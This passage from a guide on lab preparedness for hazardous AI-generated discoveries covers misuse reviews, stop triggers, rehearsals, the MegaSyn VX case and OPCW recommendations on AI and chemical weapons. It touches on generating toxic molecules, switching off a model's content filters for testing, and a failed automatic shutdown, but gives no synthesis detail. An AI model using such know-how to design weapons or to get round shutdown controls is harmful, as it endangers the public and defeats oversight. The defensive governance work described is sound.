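Before a project starts, somebody outside it should do a **misuse review**, asking what the worst use of the tool or result would be and what the lab would do if that result appeared. Half an hour is enough for most projects. *From prompts to genomes* (2026), a paper on AI that designs genetic sequences, argues that biosecurity belongs in a project's specification and shouldn't be added after the AI has generated something. For example, a drug-design company could specify that nobody may reward the generator for toxicity without a second person's agreement. Small groups may soon get some help with the review, because RAND plans a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the features developers enter.

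A lab should have written triggers, which are events that stop the work without a discussion. A tired junior researcher has to be able to recognise each one, as with "the output includes a known chemical weapon" or "animals that should have survived have died". "A result of serious concern" is useless as a trigger because people will argue about whether it has happened. Triggers based on results only work once the hazard exists, so a lab also needs a few based on plans. MegaSyn's output of VX would have set off the first trigger above, but by then the list of molecules was on the server. A rule against rewarding toxicity would have stopped Urbina before the run.

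The lab should name a decision-maker and a deputy and write down both names, with phone numbers that work at night. The deputy takes over if the decision-maker is away or made the discovery, so the two shouldn't work on the same project.

**Contacts.** A lab needs one contact in government and at least one among the defenders. Approaching them is much easier before a discovery, when asking how to send a sensitive file doesn't reveal that the lab has one. The 2022 MegaSyn paper proposed a "hotline to authorities", according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, but a chemist still has to find the right official alone. Frontier developers have better connections. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, had a week with versions of an unreleased model that had their biological content filters switched off.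 Testers who already have such access could also check a surprising result quickly.

**A secure place.** Somebody should set up the encrypted offline machine and check that two people can open it, using a dummy file.

In a rehearsal, someone puts a harmless fake result in a shared folder and announces that a trigger has fired. The others have to stop the run, find every copy of the result and reach the deputy, while an observer times them. The rehearsal should use the real off switch. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 when the company needed it, and a rehearsal on a live run might have exposed the fault earlier.

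The same six arrangements look quite different in a small company and a frontier developer:

| | Ten-person company | University group | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse review | Half an hour with a board member or outside scientist | One page attached to the project plan | A written assessment before each major training run, repeated after any surprise |
| Example of a trigger | Someone proposes rewarding a harmful property | A result that the review called unlikely | A model gets a perfect score on a test of dangerous skills |
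| Decision-maker and deputy | The founder and a board member | The professor and a colleague from another group | A senior safety manager and a deputy, with someone always on call |
| Contacts | The local FBI coordinator and one expert with security clearance | The university's export control office and the funder | Government testers, outside evaluators and software maintainers |
| Secure place | One offline laptop in a safe | A machine that shared technical staff can't open | Isolated storage for weights and results, with a record of who opens it |
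| Rehearsal | An hour a year | An hour each autumn, when new students arrive | Several a year, some unannounced |

These preparations probably take the ten-person company two or three days a year. A university group has the most trouble maintaining them, because the student who knows how to access the secure machine will graduate.

### The MegaSyn authors' ten recommendations

In 2023 the four MegaSyn authors published ten recommendations for preventing generative AI from creating chemical threats, which Ekins lists in his slides. Their own case is a fair test of them:

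| Recommendation | Would it have changed the MegaSyn case? |
|---|---|
| Learn from the Hague Ethical Guidelines | Probably not, because they don't cover computer designs specifically |
| Ask AI ethics institutes or other experts for guidance | Yes, if the team had asked before the run |
| Give computing students more ethics training | Perhaps, by raising the question years earlier |
| Train company scientists to recognise dual use | Probably, though they might still have run the test |
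| Keep a human in the loop | No, because two people chose to do it |
| Limit access with a waiting list | No, because the company was using its own model |
| Offer the model only through a controlled interface | No, for the same reason |
| Train models on encrypted data without decrypting it | No, because the team used public data |
| Disclose dual-use potential in publications | Perhaps, if earlier papers on similar models had done so |
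| Regulate software and limit access to tools and expertise | Only if the rules had covered a company's in-house work |

Asking an expert would have helped most. The team already knew people at Spiez Laboratory, who had invited Ekins to speak, and one of them might have suggested testing the idea on a harmless property. The waiting list and the controlled interface are sensible ways to keep strangers from misusing MegaSyn, but they would not have restricted its owners.

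None of the ten original recommendations explicitly includes reviewing a particular experiment before running it. Ekins added that later, and it is probably his best recommendation, as well as cheaper than most of the ten.

### What the Hague Ethical Guidelines ask of chemists

The guidelines date from 2015, when experts from 24 countries met in The Hague to draw common principles from existing codes of ethics. The text, OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, has nine elements. Several are broad, such as using chemistry to benefit humankind and supporting sustainable development. These four bear most directly on a dangerous discovery:

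- **Awareness and engagement:** Chemists should know that chemicals can serve as weapons, and should work to prevent the misuse of scientific knowledge as well as of substances.
- **Accountability:** They should protect chemicals and equipment from theft, and report any misuse of these or of scientific knowledge to the authorities.
- **Oversight:** Supervisors are also responsible for making sure that the people under them don't use chemicals, equipment or facilities for harm.
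- **Exchange of information:** Chemists should promote the sharing of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

The guidelines give little direct help to a chemist who has a list of predicted poisons. The duty to report covers misuse, and nobody has misused the list yet. They also call for chemists to share knowledge and prevent its misuse, but don't explain what to do when the two conflict.

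The guidelines were never meant to settle such cases. A later OPCW brochure, *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025), describes them as principles for each sector to adapt, not "a one-size-fits-all rulebook". A code can be anything from a statement of ideals to an enforceable part of an employment contract. A drug-design company could therefore make the accountability element far more useful by turning it into a contract clause that requires staff to stop and call the deputy when a trigger fires.

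The guidelines apply to anyone trained in chemistry and to others who handle chemicals. A programmer who trains a molecule generator may be neither.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW asked 15 experts from science and industry to spend 2025 studying what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March with 16 recommendations. One is for the OPCW to work with AI researchers, chemists and journals to teach AI developers about the convention and how their tools could undermine it. This would reach programmers whom the Hague guidelines may miss.

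The group also found that people may misuse AI unintentionally, through mistakes or a lack of awareness or expertise. It wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. Its examples include unusual patterns of requests to software that plans chemical syntheses, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors.

An authority with this list would probably have missed MegaSyn, because the team worked on its own server and bought no chemicals. The signs are better suited to companies that sell design software or laboratory services to strangers. For them, the report mentions checking customers' identities and purposes, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. A lab can still use a similar list of signs for its own triggers.

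Automation makes the triggers more urgent. The report describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. An accidental discovery there could become a physical substance before anyone reads the output, so a person or an automated system needs to check each design before a robot makes it.

### Should the OPCW map the chemistry around nerve agents?

The group's most uncomfortable recommendation is that the OPCW explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents. The work could include predicting how toxic these chemicals are and how easily detectors would find them, as well as looking for new ways to make warfare agents from uncontrolled ingredients.

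With the predictions in such a map, inspectors could prepare before an attack instead of after it. The report estimates that thousands of related chemicals might be as lethal as the known agents and fall outside current controls. Detectors usually compare a signal with a library of known substances, so new ones can be hard to identify. Little public information exists even about some of the nerve agents that countries added to the treaty's lists in 2020.

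But this would repeat the MegaSyn run on purpose and in more detail. Ekins and Urbina decided against ranking their molecules by how easily chemists could make them, but the OPCW's map could include the synthesis routes. The recommendation itself includes no security conditions. Elsewhere the report calls for access controls and audit trails on the OPCW's AI systems, but this project would need much stricter limits than a system for processing paperwork.

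Somebody also has to decide who may see the map. The OPCW answers to 193 countries, and a government that wanted a new weapon could learn a lot from a list of gaps in the controls. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group kept to science and left political considerations to the OPCW's head and its member countries. For this recommendation, the political question may be harder than the scientific one.

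The OPCW could start with the predictions that improve detectors, since a detector needs a chemical's signature, not a way to make it. The search for new synthesis routes should wait for its own misuse review. If the search goes ahead, a small team could pass on only the names of ingredients that should be controlled, and lock away or delete the rest. The group has only recommended exploring the idea, so there is still time to set these conditions.

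### Does all this burden harmless research?

Most research is harmless, and reviewing it takes time from people who could be curing diseases. *Virologist Opinions*, a 2025 paper on AI and dual-use research, warns that badly designed rules could stifle the benefits of these tools without meaningfully reducing biological risk. Ekins wonders whether others would use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science. Constant review could also teach staff to see hazards everywhere or, perhaps more likely, to complete the reviews without thinking.

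A lab can avoid much of this by fully reviewing only the projects that set off a trigger. Suppose a university department has 200 projects a year and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing every project would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. If every project instead gets a ten-minute check and 5% go on to full review, the total is about 133 hours.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues defend a similar approach to testing AI models in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They would focus on a few capabilities that could cause harm on a huge scale, using "a scalpel rather than an ax". They also prefer testing for capabilities to relying on lists of dangerous organisms, because a list can miss something new and give false confidence.

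Their priorities wouldn't suit every lab. They put pandemics first and treat toxins as less urgent because toxins don't spread from person to person. A drug-design company using these priorities might never have reviewed the MegaSyn run, so such a company needs its own triggers for review.

The more serious weakness is that people can only write triggers for dangers they have imagined, and the MegaSyn team had not considered this one until an invitation prompted them to. Every list should include a rule that anybody may stop the work if a result frightens them, without having to prove the danger is real. Some of these alarms will be false, and each may take up an afternoon. But if the lab punishes someone for raising one, other people will probably keep their concerns to themselves.
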